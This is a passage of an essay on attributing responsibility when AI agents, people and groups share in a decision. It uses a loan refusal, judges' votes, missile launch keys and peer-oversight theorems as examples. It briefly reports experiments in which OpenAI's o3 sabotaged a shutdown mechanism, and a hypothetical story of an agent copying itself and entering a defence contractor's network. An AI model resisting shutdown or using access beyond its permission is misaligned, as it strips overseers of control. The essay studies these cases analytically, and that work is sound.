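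*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of a system. It proposes examining how a system processes information instead, and reserves agency for the highest of three classes of processing.

The dispute matters less for attribution than it may seem, because once an investigator has fixed the variables, whether a component adapts is a matter of fact that other people can check. The choice of variables is also not entirely "arbitrary". Kenton and colleagues require that one can measure each variable and intervene on it, and that no value of one variable excludes a value of another. An investigator of the loan refusal should also require the model to include every point at which someone could have caught the wrong record. Otherwise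 the lender could remove the clerk from the analysis by leaving the release out of the model.

### Testing the parts of the loan example

To apply the test, we ask whether each part would act differently if its action had different consequences and it had a chance to learn of the change.

| Part | Imagined change | Likely response | Agent at this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | The lender sends back any record with the wrong date of birth | A language-model agent starts to compare dates; a fixed search script goes on matching names | Depends on the software |
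| Scoring model | The lender starts to refuse high scores instead of low ones | None: the same record still gets 430 | No, but the bureau that trains it is |
| Orchestrating agent, comparing the score with 600 | A draft refusal now causes the lender to pay out the loan | None, because the rule is fixed | No |
| Clerk | Released refusals become final, with no appeal | An attentive clerk checks more carefully; one who clicks by reflex doesn't | Yes, if attentive |
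| Board | Applicants who score just under 600 start to repay as reliably as those above | The board lowers the cut-off at its next review | Yes |

The test applies to individual steps, not to whole programs. The orchestrating agent may adapt when it chooses how to divide up a task and still compare scores with 600 as mechanically as a thermostat. A vendor's use of the word "agent" for its product doesn't show whether any particular step passes the test. People's behaviour also has to be judged step by step. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others", which describes the clerk who clicks by reflex.

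The test gives different results from Bergstra's definition. The retrieval agent took no decision in Bergstra's sense, since its output didn't refuse anyone anything, but it may well have been an agent when it chose the record. The test also doesn't establish fault. The mistake happened at the retrieval step whether an adaptive program or a fixed script ran it, and the applicant couldn't tell which.

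The lender as a whole would also pass the test, because it would refuse fewer people if refusals started to cost it more than defaults. By this test, a group can be an agent even if some of its members are too, which raises the question of when the group, rather than one of its members, took the decision.

### Three judges and a verdict

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a contract prohibited a certain action and the defendant did it. The example comes from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986). *Paradoxes*, an online introduction to the theory of collective judgments, sets it out as follows.

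| | Did the contract rule out the action? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on liability directly, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the two underlying questions and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. Each judge is consistent, but the three majority answers contradict one another. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

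If the court votes on the underlying questions and finds the defendant liable, then on Bergstra's view that each member takes a group's decision, judges 2 and 3 have taken a decision that they both think is wrong in law. With a third requirement, such as that the claimant suffered a loss, the court could find the defendant liable even though all three judges think the defendant is not. This happens if each judge rejects a different requirement, because every requirement then passes by two votes to one.

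*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) reports that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit had shown the dilemma to be one case of a more general impossibility, so a different way of counting majorities won't remove it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) explains that to be consistent, a group may have to stop settling each question by its members' opinions on that question. It may then end up with a view that no member holds.

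The dilemma shows that we can't always find out who took a group's decision by looking for the members who agreed with it. It doesn't show that the court is an agent, because one could still say that the judges together caused the verdict by voting as they did under a procedure they accepted. Whoever chose the procedure also affected the verdict, since the other procedure would have cleared the defendant even if the judges had held the same opinions.

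### What makes a group an agent

Building on earlier work with Pettit, List gives three conditions for being an agent. The entity must have states that represent how things are (its "beliefs"), states that represent how it would like things to be (its "goals"), and the capacity to act on those beliefs in pursuit of those goals. List holds that being able to predict something by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it meets these conditions, but is not the same as meeting them.

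The argument that some groups really are agents is based on how we explain their behaviour. Economists explain a firm's prices by treating the firm as an agent with aims, and scholars of international relations explain the conduct of states in the same way. List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. This reasoning doesn't apply to the pedestrians on a street, or to workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

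These conditions don't require the members to agree. Bergstra doubted that a large parliament could share an intention, but on List's account a group agent can have goals its members don't share, and can contain deep disagreements and power struggles.

The lender in the loan example probably counts as an agent. It keeps records of what borrowers do, wants to limit its losses, and lends or refuses accordingly. The four parties that handled the application don't together form another agent, because we can explain everything that happened by describing what each of them received and passed on.

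List sets three further requirements for an agent to be answerable. It must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, it must have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and it must have control over which option it takes. A dog fails the first requirement. A well-organised company can meet all three, for example through a compliance department that can stop a bad practice. Our lender had reasonable access to the information it needed, assuming the application form had a field for date of birth, and it had control because its clerk could reverse any draft.

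### From groups to machines

List thinks that the same conditions apply to AI. On this view, group agents are a special case of AI, with social instead of electronic hardware, so anyone who accepts that a company can be responsible has no principled reason to exclude a machine. In 2021 List saw "a big gap" between the goal-directed behaviour common in AI systems and the moral agency that responsibility requires. Arbel and colleagues point out that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, now tries to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless even when users or Anthropic's own staff demand otherwise. This is an attempt at something like List's first requirement. It is hard to tell from outside whether the model judges its choices or only reproduces approved patterns.

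A team of AI programs might also form a group agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI agents can form one as people form corporations, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. They describe a team that produces a financial report none of its members could produce alone. An orchestrating agent gets a second agent to search for filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends.

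But a group can have a joint ability without being an agent. Strikers can close a factory that no single worker could, but List doesn't count them as a group agent. To be one, the reporting team would need goals of its own that guide what it does even when they differ from each member's. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such collectives could emerge, but don't report finding one. Until someone does, it is safer to attribute a team's output to its members and the people who set it up.

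### Can members hide behind the group?

One worry about treating groups as agents is that their members will use them to avoid blame. If the lender took the decision, the clerk, the board and whoever configured the retrieval agent may all feel that they are not responsible. Thompson similarly criticised people who fine an organisation without examining the responsibility of individuals within it.

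List argues that a group's responsibility adds to that of its members and doesn't replace it. Members are responsible if they played one of three roles. Those in an enacting role carry out the group's action knowingly, willingly and without coercion. Those in an authorising role, such as directors and owners, permit it. Those in a design role set up the organisation or its procedures. The same roles apply to people who operate, approve or build an AI system. In the loan example, the board had an authorising role, and whoever configured the retrieval agent had a design role. The clerk carried out the refusal but didn't know about the namesake, so on List's wording may not have had an enacting role, unless the clerk should have checked.

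Blaming only a company can let its members escape responsibility, but List is more concerned that the company itself will escape it. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company. But the law looked for guilty individuals and did not treat the company itself as a responsible agent, so nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

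Critics can also object that a company responds to moral reasons only because some of its employees do, so its capacity for responsibility may derive from theirs. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), whom List cites as opponents, deny that either robots or collective agents can be morally responsible. List replies that it matters only whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, not how it does so. This is plausible for a company that reviews complaints and changes its practices, but much less so for one whose complaints department can only apologise.

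The danger that people will evade responsibility is greater with machines, because a company can delegate risky decisions to them and then excuse almost anything by blaming the algorithm. List therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility.

### Counting agents that copy themselves

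To hold an AI system responsible, or even to say that it acted, one has to know where it begins and ends. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI agent improve their slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. The household's voice assistant helps coordinate the work, and some of the agents consult an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. One agent is listed in the log as having approved the connection, but nobody claims that agent, and the small models no longer exist.

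The eighteen copies might count as one agent, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. Models from different companies worked together so closely that they might also count as one agent. An agent can change gradually, through new instructions and updated software, until nothing of the original remains. An observer can't identify an agent by its hardware, because a single conversation may move between chips in several data centres. An observer also can't infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, since two copies may act alike for different reasons.

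Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action of an AI to the human principal behind it, from "thick" identification, which sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law needs both, because principals can't watch everything their agents do. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, we want the law to be able to punish the assistant and not only the shop. Similarly, they argue, the law will have to give AI agents incentives of their own, which only work if they are applied to the right agent.

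They explain this with twins called Anna and Betty. People blame Anna for whatever either twin does. Punishing Anna will not deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does so that Betty can carry on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, where it must punish both. The number of agents depends on how the twins' goals are connected, not on how many bodies there are.

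Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some AI models care about their copies. They cite experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. The inference is shaky, because telling models this also makes the situation more dramatic, and other changes in wording had larger effects.

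On the twins' principle, eighteen copies that pursue exactly the same goal are one agent. The causal test gives the same answer, because its algorithm merges agents that share a utility. Counting the copies as one makes sense for someone who wants to change how they behave, but not for someone tracing an error, since only one of the eighteen may have misread a network setting. So there may be no single correct count. In the loan example, the lender might run fifty copies of the retrieval agent, each of which disappears when it finishes with an application. The trace should identify the copy that attached the wrong record and show what that copy saw. Correcting that copy would be pointless, even if it still existed, because all fifty share the instructions that produced the mistake.

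Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to solve both problems. Identifiable humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court, and an action would count as its own only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. This would settle the thin question for every certified action. They expect self-interest to settle the thick question. AIs that control an A-corp's money would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources, so the survivors would behave like coherent agents.

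That last part is a prediction, and ordinary companies are a reason to doubt it, since many survive for decades with departments that work against each other. The certificate would be useful even if the prediction were wrong. If the unclaimed agent in the router case had used a certificate, an investigator could have found out whom it was acting for.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In the formal work mentioned earlier, a responsibility gap is an outcome for which no single agent is responsible, and the next section explains how decision procedures create such gaps. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) used the term in a second sense, for cases in which a machine acts but nobody can fairly hold either the machine or any person to account. From the passage that List quotes, one can set out the argument in steps:

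1. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does.
2. This is fair only if they are able to predict how the machine will behave.
3. With machines that go on learning, they are in principle unable to do so.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible, and traditional ideas of responsibility offer nobody else.
5. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept the gap.

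The second step is the weakest. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses makers and operators, and everyday cases support this doubt. We blame someone who lights a firework in a dry field, even though they can't predict where the sparks will land, because they could foresee the risk. People who release a learning machine can often foresee the risk too.

List nevertheless believes that such gaps are possible. A complex system can cause harm even when everyone involved has been careful. List borrows a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists if an entity that can act but can't bear responsibility does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who had done the same thing would have been. Because the entity must be able to act, the definition excludes natural disasters, in which nobody acted.

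Several philosophers deny that this leaves a gap, or that it would matter much. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that responsibility takes several forms, some of which still apply in the cases that worry Matthias. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, asks those who believe in the gap to explain more precisely when it occurs and why it should concern anyone. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, argue that if the harm was blameless, no blame is missing, and if it wasn't, the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real danger is a "control gap", in which a machine has too little control over its own behaviour to keep its risks acceptable.

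The dilemma is a good reply to Matthias, but it works less well against List, who accepts that careful designers can bear some blame but argues that it may be too small for the harm. That is a problem only if we are entitled to expect as much blame as a human wrongdoer would have attracted. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would say that we aren't, and this seems right when the machine has no capacity for wrongdoing. Victims may still feel that something is missing, but they can reasonably demand only compensation and a safer machine.

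Compensation doesn't require blame, and List suggests strict liability for owners or operators as a fallback. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to List's main proposal. It argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to take over liability can fill a responsibility gap only if holding the group responsible is already justified on independent grounds, so a company doesn't come to deserve blame just by promising to pay.

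The loan refusal doesn't contain a gap in Matthias's sense, because many people share a name, so whoever configured the retrieval agent could have foreseen a mix-up, and the clerk could have reversed the draft. A gap would require different facts. Suppose the retrieval agent had learned in use to match records by some feature that careful testing didn't reveal, and the file that reached the clerk looked normal. Perhaps no individual would then deserve blame for the refusal. The lender would still have chosen to let a learning program select people's credit records, and would still have to correct the refusal.

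## Who could have prevented the outcome

Even when every participant is clearly an agent, the rules of a procedure can give several people the power to change the result, or give it to nobody. Logicians and game theorists study this by asking whether each participant could, at some point, have guaranteed a different outcome. The answer depends only on the rules and the moves people made, so they can prove results about whole classes of procedures.

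The idea goes back to the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action "only if he could have done otherwise", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969. Frankfurt also constructed cases in which the principle fails, as Mohsen and Naumov point out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026). Formal work has adopted the principle in a stronger form, in which "could have done otherwise" means having a strategy that prevents the outcome no matter what the others do. Under this definition, called counterfactual responsibility, anyone who had such a strategy counts as responsible if the outcome occurs.

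Someone is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it, whether or not they were at fault. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* gives the example of one author's uncle, who braked at a yellow light just before a lorry smashed into the back of his car. The uncle would have avoided the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have avoided it by braking. The uncle alone is therefore counterfactually responsible, although he was only trying to obey the law.

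### Working backward from the endings

One can draw a decision procedure as a tree. It starts at a single point, the root, and at each point an agent chooses one of several branches. Every path ends in a leaf, which carries a result such as "approved" or "refused". To find the points from which a clerk, say, can force an approval, we start at the leaves and work backward:

1. Mark every leaf that carries the result "approved".
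2. Where the clerk moves, mark the point if at least one branch leads to a marked point, because the clerk can take that branch.
3. Where someone else moves, mark the point only if all its branches lead to marked points, because the clerk can't choose among them.
4. Where several agents move at once, mark the point if the clerk has a move that leads to a marked point whatever the others do.

Game theorists call this method backward induction. The clerk is counterfactually responsible for a refusal if the path that led to it passes through a marked point, because the clerk could have forced an approval from there and didn't.

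### Two keys and a President

Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, applies the test to the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. The President must first authorise a launch. Two officers must then simultaneously turn two keys placed six feet apart, and if either doesn't, the missiles don't launch. The procedure has five possible endings.

| President | Officer A | Officer B | Result | Who could have forced the opposite result? |
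|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds authority | No move | No move | No launch | Nobody |
| Authorises | Turns the key | Doesn't turn | No launch | Nobody |
| Authorises | Doesn't turn | Turns the key | No launch | Nobody |
| Authorises | Doesn't turn | Doesn't turn | No launch | Nobody |
| Authorises | Turns the key | Turns the key | Launch | All three |

All three people are responsible for a launch, since the President could have withheld authority and each officer could have left the key alone. Nobody is responsible for a failure to launch. A President who withholds authority couldn't have guaranteed a launch by giving it, because either officer might have refused. Officer B isn't responsible even in the second row, where A turned the key, because the officers act simultaneously and B couldn't be sure that turning the other key would cause a launch. If B acted second and saw A's key turn,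 B would be responsible in that row, but nobody would be responsible for the other three failures.

The same procedure therefore has diffusion for one outcome and a gap for the other. Naumov counts only a launch as undesirable and so classifies the procedure as free of gaps. Findings in this field can seem contradictory when some count a gap for every outcome and others only for a harmful one.

### Procedures in which someone is always responsible

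Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao introduced the term "elected dictatorship" for a procedure in which every path passes a point where one agent alone can settle the result either way. The earlier moves determine who gets that power, and no election is necessary. A plain dictatorship is the special case in which one agent has it from the start. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* reports that Naumov and Tao proved that a procedure has no responsibility gap for either result if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. This holds for procedures with a yes-or-no result in which everyone knows all the earlier moves, even if several agents move at once.

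One direction is easy to show, because anyone on the path who could have forced either result could have forced the one that didn't occur.

For the other direction, two agents can never have opposite powers at the same point. If one could force yes and another could force no, they could both use their strategies, and the result would have to be both yes and no. Now suppose that some path contains no dictator. At the earliest point on this path where any agent can force a result, say that Ann can force yes. She can't also force no, or she would be a dictator. From here the procedure can continue so that Ann keeps the power to force yes and never gains the power to force no. She can make moves that preserve her power, and the others can always reply in a way that denies her the opposite power, because otherwise she would have had it already. This path ends in yes. Before Ann had her power,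 nobody could force anything, and afterwards nobody else could force no because she could force yes. Nobody could ever have prevented the result, so the procedure has a gap.

In the missile procedure, the President is in Ann's position. The President can force "no launch" from the root but can't force a launch, and every ending without a launch is a gap.

The theorem covers much less if only one result is harmful, which is encouraging because most organisations don't want dictators, elected or not. Suppose two factories share a river and the fish die only if both pollute it. If the fish die, there is no gap, because each factory could have saved them by not polluting, and neither factory is a dictator. There is a gap if neither factory pollutes, because neither could have killed the fish alone, but people rarely need to hold anyone responsible for a good result.

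The theorem also needs a change when agents don't know everything that has happened. In 2017, two candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England drew straws after a tied vote. Naumov points out that the candidate who drew the short straw technically had a winning strategy, which was to draw the long one. It would be absurd to call that candidate responsible for losing, so under imperfect information an agent is responsible only if it knew which action would prevent the outcome. Naumov and Tao distinguish two variants of elected dictatorship, a narrower "epistemic" one and a wider "semi-epistemic" one. Under the knowledge condition, every procedure in the narrower class is free of gaps, and every procedure free of gaps belongs to the wider class, but neither converse is true.

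### Procedures in which at most one agent is responsible

An elected dictatorship always has someone responsible but may have more than one. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, use the veto procedure in the US Constitution as an example, treating Congress as a single agent. Congress can reject a bill or pass it to the President, who can sign or veto it, and Congress can then override the veto or let the bill die. Congress can force either result from the start, so it is a dictator, and it is responsible at all four endings. The President is responsible at only one of them, when the bill dies after a veto, because signing it would have made it law. At that ending, responsibility is diffused between the two. (The paper's introduction lists this procedure among those that are not elected dictatorships, but by its own formal definition it is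 one.)

This result depends heavily on treating Congress as one agent. If we modelled each member separately, no member would be a dictator, and a bill could fail even though no single agent could have saved it.

Naumov and Tao prove that if agents move one at a time and know all earlier moves, any procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, however many possible results it has. Such a procedure therefore has no gaps either. Their proof shrinks the tree by merging consecutive moves of the same agent and branches that make no difference, without changing anyone's powers. In the smallest such tree, an agent who moves last and picks one of several results is responsible for it. If a different agent could earlier have steered the procedure to a part of the tree where that result never occurs, that agent is responsible too, which is diffusion. To avoid diffusion, every agent who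 moves last must be able to choose any possible result, which makes that agent a dictator.

With only two agents, the procedure must be a plain dictatorship. The agents are in effect competing to become dictator first, and in a finite contest of this kind, one of the two always has a winning strategy. That agent can therefore force any result from the root.

With three agents, a procedure can make exactly one agent responsible without letting anyone force a result at the start. In an invented colonial example, the Assembly sends a bill either to the King, who decides, or to the Governor, who passes it on to the King or returns it to the Assembly for a final vote. Only whoever makes the final decision is responsible. But this means the Governor is never responsible, even after choosing who decides.

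Designers who only want to avoid harm have more freedom, and one of their main tools is the order in which agents act. Naumov describes two self-driving cars that will collide if both slow down or both keep going. If they choose simultaneously, neither can guarantee that they avoid a collision, but if one announces its choice first, the other can always avoid it and is responsible if it doesn't. With three cars that collide only if all three choose the same action, moving in turn closes the responsibility gap but makes the last two cars responsible. Hiding the first car's choice from the second leaves only the third responsible, because the second no longer knows which action is safe. This makes the blame clearer, but withholding information from a car is an undesirable feature in a safety system.

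### Peer oversight

Mohsen and Naumov (August 2026) treat having several responsible agents as a goal. A procedure has "peer k-oversight" if, for each harmful outcome, at least k agents are counterfactually responsible.

Their simplest example has three factories and three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of the two lakes it borders, and if two factories choose the same lake, its fish die, which counts as harm. When the factories choose in turn, six of the eight possible endings are harmful. In two of these, the last factory is responsible, because it could have picked the free lake. In the other four, harm was already unavoidable when the last factory chose, but the factory before it couldn't have guaranteed safety either, since the last factory might have chosen badly.

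If one company controls the last two factories, this gap closes, because the company can always use the two lakes that the first factory left free. It doesn't help if the company controls the first two factories instead, since the third factory can still spoil any plan.

A larger example has six factories, four on each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four put a load into it. A single AI agent that made all six choices would be responsible for any harm. Mohsen and Naumov also divide the choices between two agents, one for the first three factories and one for the last three. Either agent can put one load into each lake, which limits every lake to three loads whatever the other agent does. Both are therefore responsible if any fish die.

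They prove that this generalises. If some division of control ensures that at least k agents are responsible for every harm, then a division among just k agents does so too. The proof gives each point in the procedure a number, which is 0 where harm is certain and rises with the number of avoidable mistakes that still separate it from harm. A single move can lower the number by at most one, and there is always a move that doesn't lower it. In the new division, agent 1 controls every point numbered 1, agent 2 every point numbered 2, and so on up to k. To get from k to 0, the procedure must pass through every number in between, so each of the k agents must make a mistake it could have avoided. Each could therefore have prevented the harm alone.

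Designers can use the same numbers to design such procedures. A computer calculates the numbers by working backward from the harmful endings. If the starting point's number is at least k, the computer assigns the points to agents as above. Otherwise, no division of control will work. In the three-factory example, the starting point's number is 1, so no arrangement can make two agents responsible for every harm. The calculation takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the map of the procedure grows.

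The map can become enormous, however, because every factory with two options doubles the number of endings. Six factories already give 64. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* considers procedures written compactly as logical formulas, in which each agent acts once in a fixed order. To rule out a gap, one must check that for every harmful combination of actions, some agent could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did afterwards. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for problems of this form. Ruling out diffusion belongs to a lower level of difficulty but is still hard. Surprisingly, ruling out both together also belongs to that lower level, so it is easier in this sense than ruling out gaps alone.

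### Is it bad to have several responsible agents?

Naumov is an author on both sides of this apparent disagreement. *Responsible Mechanism Design* treats diffusion as generally undesirable because it leads to a "circle of blame", where everyone points at someone else, and to the bystander effect, where people leave it to others to intervene. In the paper with Mohsen, the additional responsible agents protect against AI agents that make mistakes or go rogue. If k agents collude to cause harm, one more agent with the power to prevent it can still do so. Separation of duty, a similar principle in computer security, requires different users to carry out certain crucial steps.

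The two papers describe the same arrangement but value it differently because one focuses on finding someone to answer for the harm afterwards and the other on preventing it. Prevention matters more for a missile launch, so an officer's power to refuse is worth keeping even if it makes it harder to tell who started the war. For a minor clerical error that someone can correct the next day, having a single person in charge may be worth more than a second check.

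The benefit of peer oversight depends largely on whether each agent is as careful as it would be alone. Under the theorem, each of the k agents has a strategy to prevent harm, but it may not use it. If a clerk stops reading drafts because a supervisor will check them later, the supervisor's power to prevent mistakes has made the clerk's power less useful. AI agents may not become lazy in this way, but two copies of one model may well overlook the same mistake, even though the definition of peer oversight counts them as two agents. An organisation can also separate prevention from accountability by giving several agents the power to stop a harm and naming one of them in advance to answer for it.

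### Who made the outcome unavoidable?

A rival test is based on what an agent did rather than what it could have prevented. Philosophers developed it in STIT ("seeing to it that") logic. In its simplest form, an agent sees to an outcome if its action made that outcome inevitable when a different one had been possible. No one is therefore responsible for outcomes that were already inevitable, such as the sunrise.

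*Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the difference with an athlete who decides not to compete in the Olympics. She sees to it that she doesn't win a gold medal, but she couldn't have guaranteed winning one. The table compares this with three of Naumov's cases. The two lorries in the table avoid a collision only if lorry A slows down and lorry B keeps its speed.

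| What happens | Who could have prevented it? | Who made it unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| The President authorises a launch and both officers turn their keys | All three | Nobody |
| Both lorries slow down and collide | Nobody | Lorry B |
| A driver passes control to an autopilot, which passes it back, and the driver hits a pedestrian | Driver and autopilot | Driver |
| The athlete stays at home and wins no medal | Nobody | The athlete |

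The officers acted at the same time and neither key was enough on its own, so nobody made the launch unavoidable. But when agents move one at a time, exactly one of them always removes the last alternative to the outcome, unless the outcome was certain from the start. For such procedures, the simple form of the test has neither gaps nor diffusion, which seems ideal for attribution.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) counts an agent as seeing to an outcome only if the agent made it certain, could have guaranteed it from the start, and kept that ability throughout. Suppose a doctor leaves a critically ill patient unattended for six days and then gives a treatment that is sure to work. The treatment made the cure certain, but we wouldn't credit the doctor with seeing to it that the patient recovered, because the patient could have died during those six days.

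Shi's main example is Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. Beach petitioned for clemency in 2014. Under the rules at the time, a state board could deny the petition or recommend it to the Governor, who could grant or refuse it. If the board denied it, nobody was counterfactually responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The board couldn't have guaranteed his release, because the Governor might have refused, and the Governor never got to choose. But the board did see to it that he stayed in prison. Shi proves that in any procedure with two agents who move in turn, someone is responsible on at least one of the two tests, unless the outcome was inevitable.

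That guarantee fails with three agents. In December 2014, a bill in the Montana legislature proposed to let the Governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then denied the petition, nobody would have been responsible on either test. The board could no longer have guaranteed from the start that Beach would stay in prison, since the legislature might have bypassed it. This result is questionable because the board's denial would have had the same effect as before. It suggests that Shi's extra condition, which works well for the doctor, is too strict for people who join a procedure late. The Montana House actually approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.

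### Responsibility for the gap itself

When nobody is responsible for an outcome, somebody may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. If the Montana bill fails, Shi assigns this responsibility to the legislature, which could have prevented the gap by passing the bill, and to the board. Jiang and Naumov (2025) give a more familiar example in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. If a reviewer neglects a paper submitted to a conference, the reviewer is responsible. If the paper never had a reviewer, the committee chair is responsible for that gap. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a gap at this second level too.

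Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in a fixed order, and cause a harm, someone is responsible at level n or below. The alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Suppose three factories decide in turn whether to pollute a river, and the waste from any one of them would kill the fish. The first holds back and the other two pollute. The last two could have saved the fish by both holding back, so both are to blame on the group account. On the higher-order account, only the second factory is responsible, because if it had held back, the third would have been the only one to blame.

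This gives an investigator one responsible party instead of two, but not obviously the right one. The third factory also chose to pollute, and it avoids responsibility only because the fish were already doomed. Higher-order responsibility is more convincing when it falls on people whose job was to organise the work, such as the conference chair. Thompson proposes appointing overseers for the design of procedures, which would give organisations such a person in advance.

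### The clerk, the lender and the missing approval

In the loan example, only the clerk could have guaranteed an approval, by reversing the draft refusal. If the retrieval agent had attached the right record, the clerk would have received a draft approval but could have reversed that too. The same applies to the orchestrating agent and to the board, which could have set a lower cut-off. The clerk alone is therefore counterfactually responsible for the refusal. The result is the same under the seeing-to-it test, because the clerk also made the refusal unavoidable.

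In fact the clerk is a dictator, and on paper the lender's procedure is perfect, with no gaps and no diffusion. This gives us reason to doubt that the test measures who went wrong. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, by Karimian, Khan and Lesperance, studies two kinds of responsibility in one framework. One is based on strategies, and the other, which has received much less attention, is based on an agent's actual causal contribution. The retrieval agent's mistake is a causal contribution.

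The clerk's knowledge also matters. The clerk knew how to prevent a refusal, but the applicant's complaint is that the refusal was wrong. If a sound draft and a mistaken one looked identical, neither releasing nor reversing the draft was sure to give the right result, and the clerk was in the same position as the candidate with the straws. But if the file contained a date of birth to compare, the clerk could have prevented the mistake by comparing the dates and reversing the draft if they differed. Whether the clerk is responsible for the mistake, and not just for the refusal, depends on whether that check was possible.

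Now suppose the lender changes the rule so that an approval needs both the orchestrating agent and the clerk to agree. The orchestrating agent decides first, and its refusals are final. Assume for now that it has a real choice.

| Orchestrating agent | Clerk | Result | Who could have prevented it? | Who saw to it, on Shi's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No move | Refusal | Nobody | Orchestrating agent |
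| Approves | Refuses | Refusal | Clerk | Clerk |
| Approves | Approves | Approval | Both | Nobody |

This has the same structure as the Montana procedure. If the orchestrating agent refuses, there is a responsibility gap, because the agent couldn't have guaranteed approval when the clerk might have blocked it. At the second level, the orchestrating agent is responsible, because by approving it would have ensured that any refusal was the clerk's. If the loan is approved, both are responsible. The lender may like this rule because it gives peer oversight with k = 2 against bad loans, but applicants can face refusals that no one could individually have prevented. If a refusal required both of them instead, the oversight would protect applicants and the gap would arise for approvals.

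The orchestrating agent has no real choice, however, because it applies a fixed rule. Once we remove it from the tree, the retrieval agent either triggers a final refusal by attaching the namesake's record or sends the application to the clerk by attaching the right one. The refusal is still a gap on the strategy test, because the clerk could also have refused the application with the right record attached. But the retrieval agent now counts as having made the refusal unavoidable, and it is responsible for the gap at the second level. Both answers assume that the retrieval agent could tell the records apart. Shi and Naumov found that when agents lack such knowledge, gaps may remain at every level.

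## How much each agent contributed to the outcome

Under the strategy test, the clerk alone was responsible for the loan refusal, although the retrieval agent had made the mistake. To find out what the retrieval agent contributed, an investigator needs a causal test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if one participant had acted differently. Computer scientists have defined this comparison precisely and used it to give each participant a numerical degree of responsibility or share of the outcome.

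### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. A model of the loan refusal needs only five variables.

| Variable | What determines it | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Record | How the retrieval agent matches names | The namesake's |
| Score | 710 for the applicant's record, 430 for the namesake's | 430 |
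| Draft | Approval if the score is at least 600, otherwise refusal | Refusal |
| Clerk's action | How the clerk reviews drafts | Release |
| Letter | Same as the draft if the clerk releases it, the opposite if the clerk reverses it | Refusal |

Some influences, such as the reason the retrieval agent matched on names alone, lie outside the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the variables that represent them exogenous. A context is a full set of values for these variables. In a model without feedback loops, each context leads to exactly one result, which we find by solving the equations in order.

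The equations work in one direction only, like assignments in a computer program. The record determines the score, but typing in a different score would not change the record. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we make an intervention, which means we replace one variable's equation with a fixed value and solve the others again. If we set the record to the applicant's own, the score becomes 710, the draft becomes an approval, and the clerk releases it.

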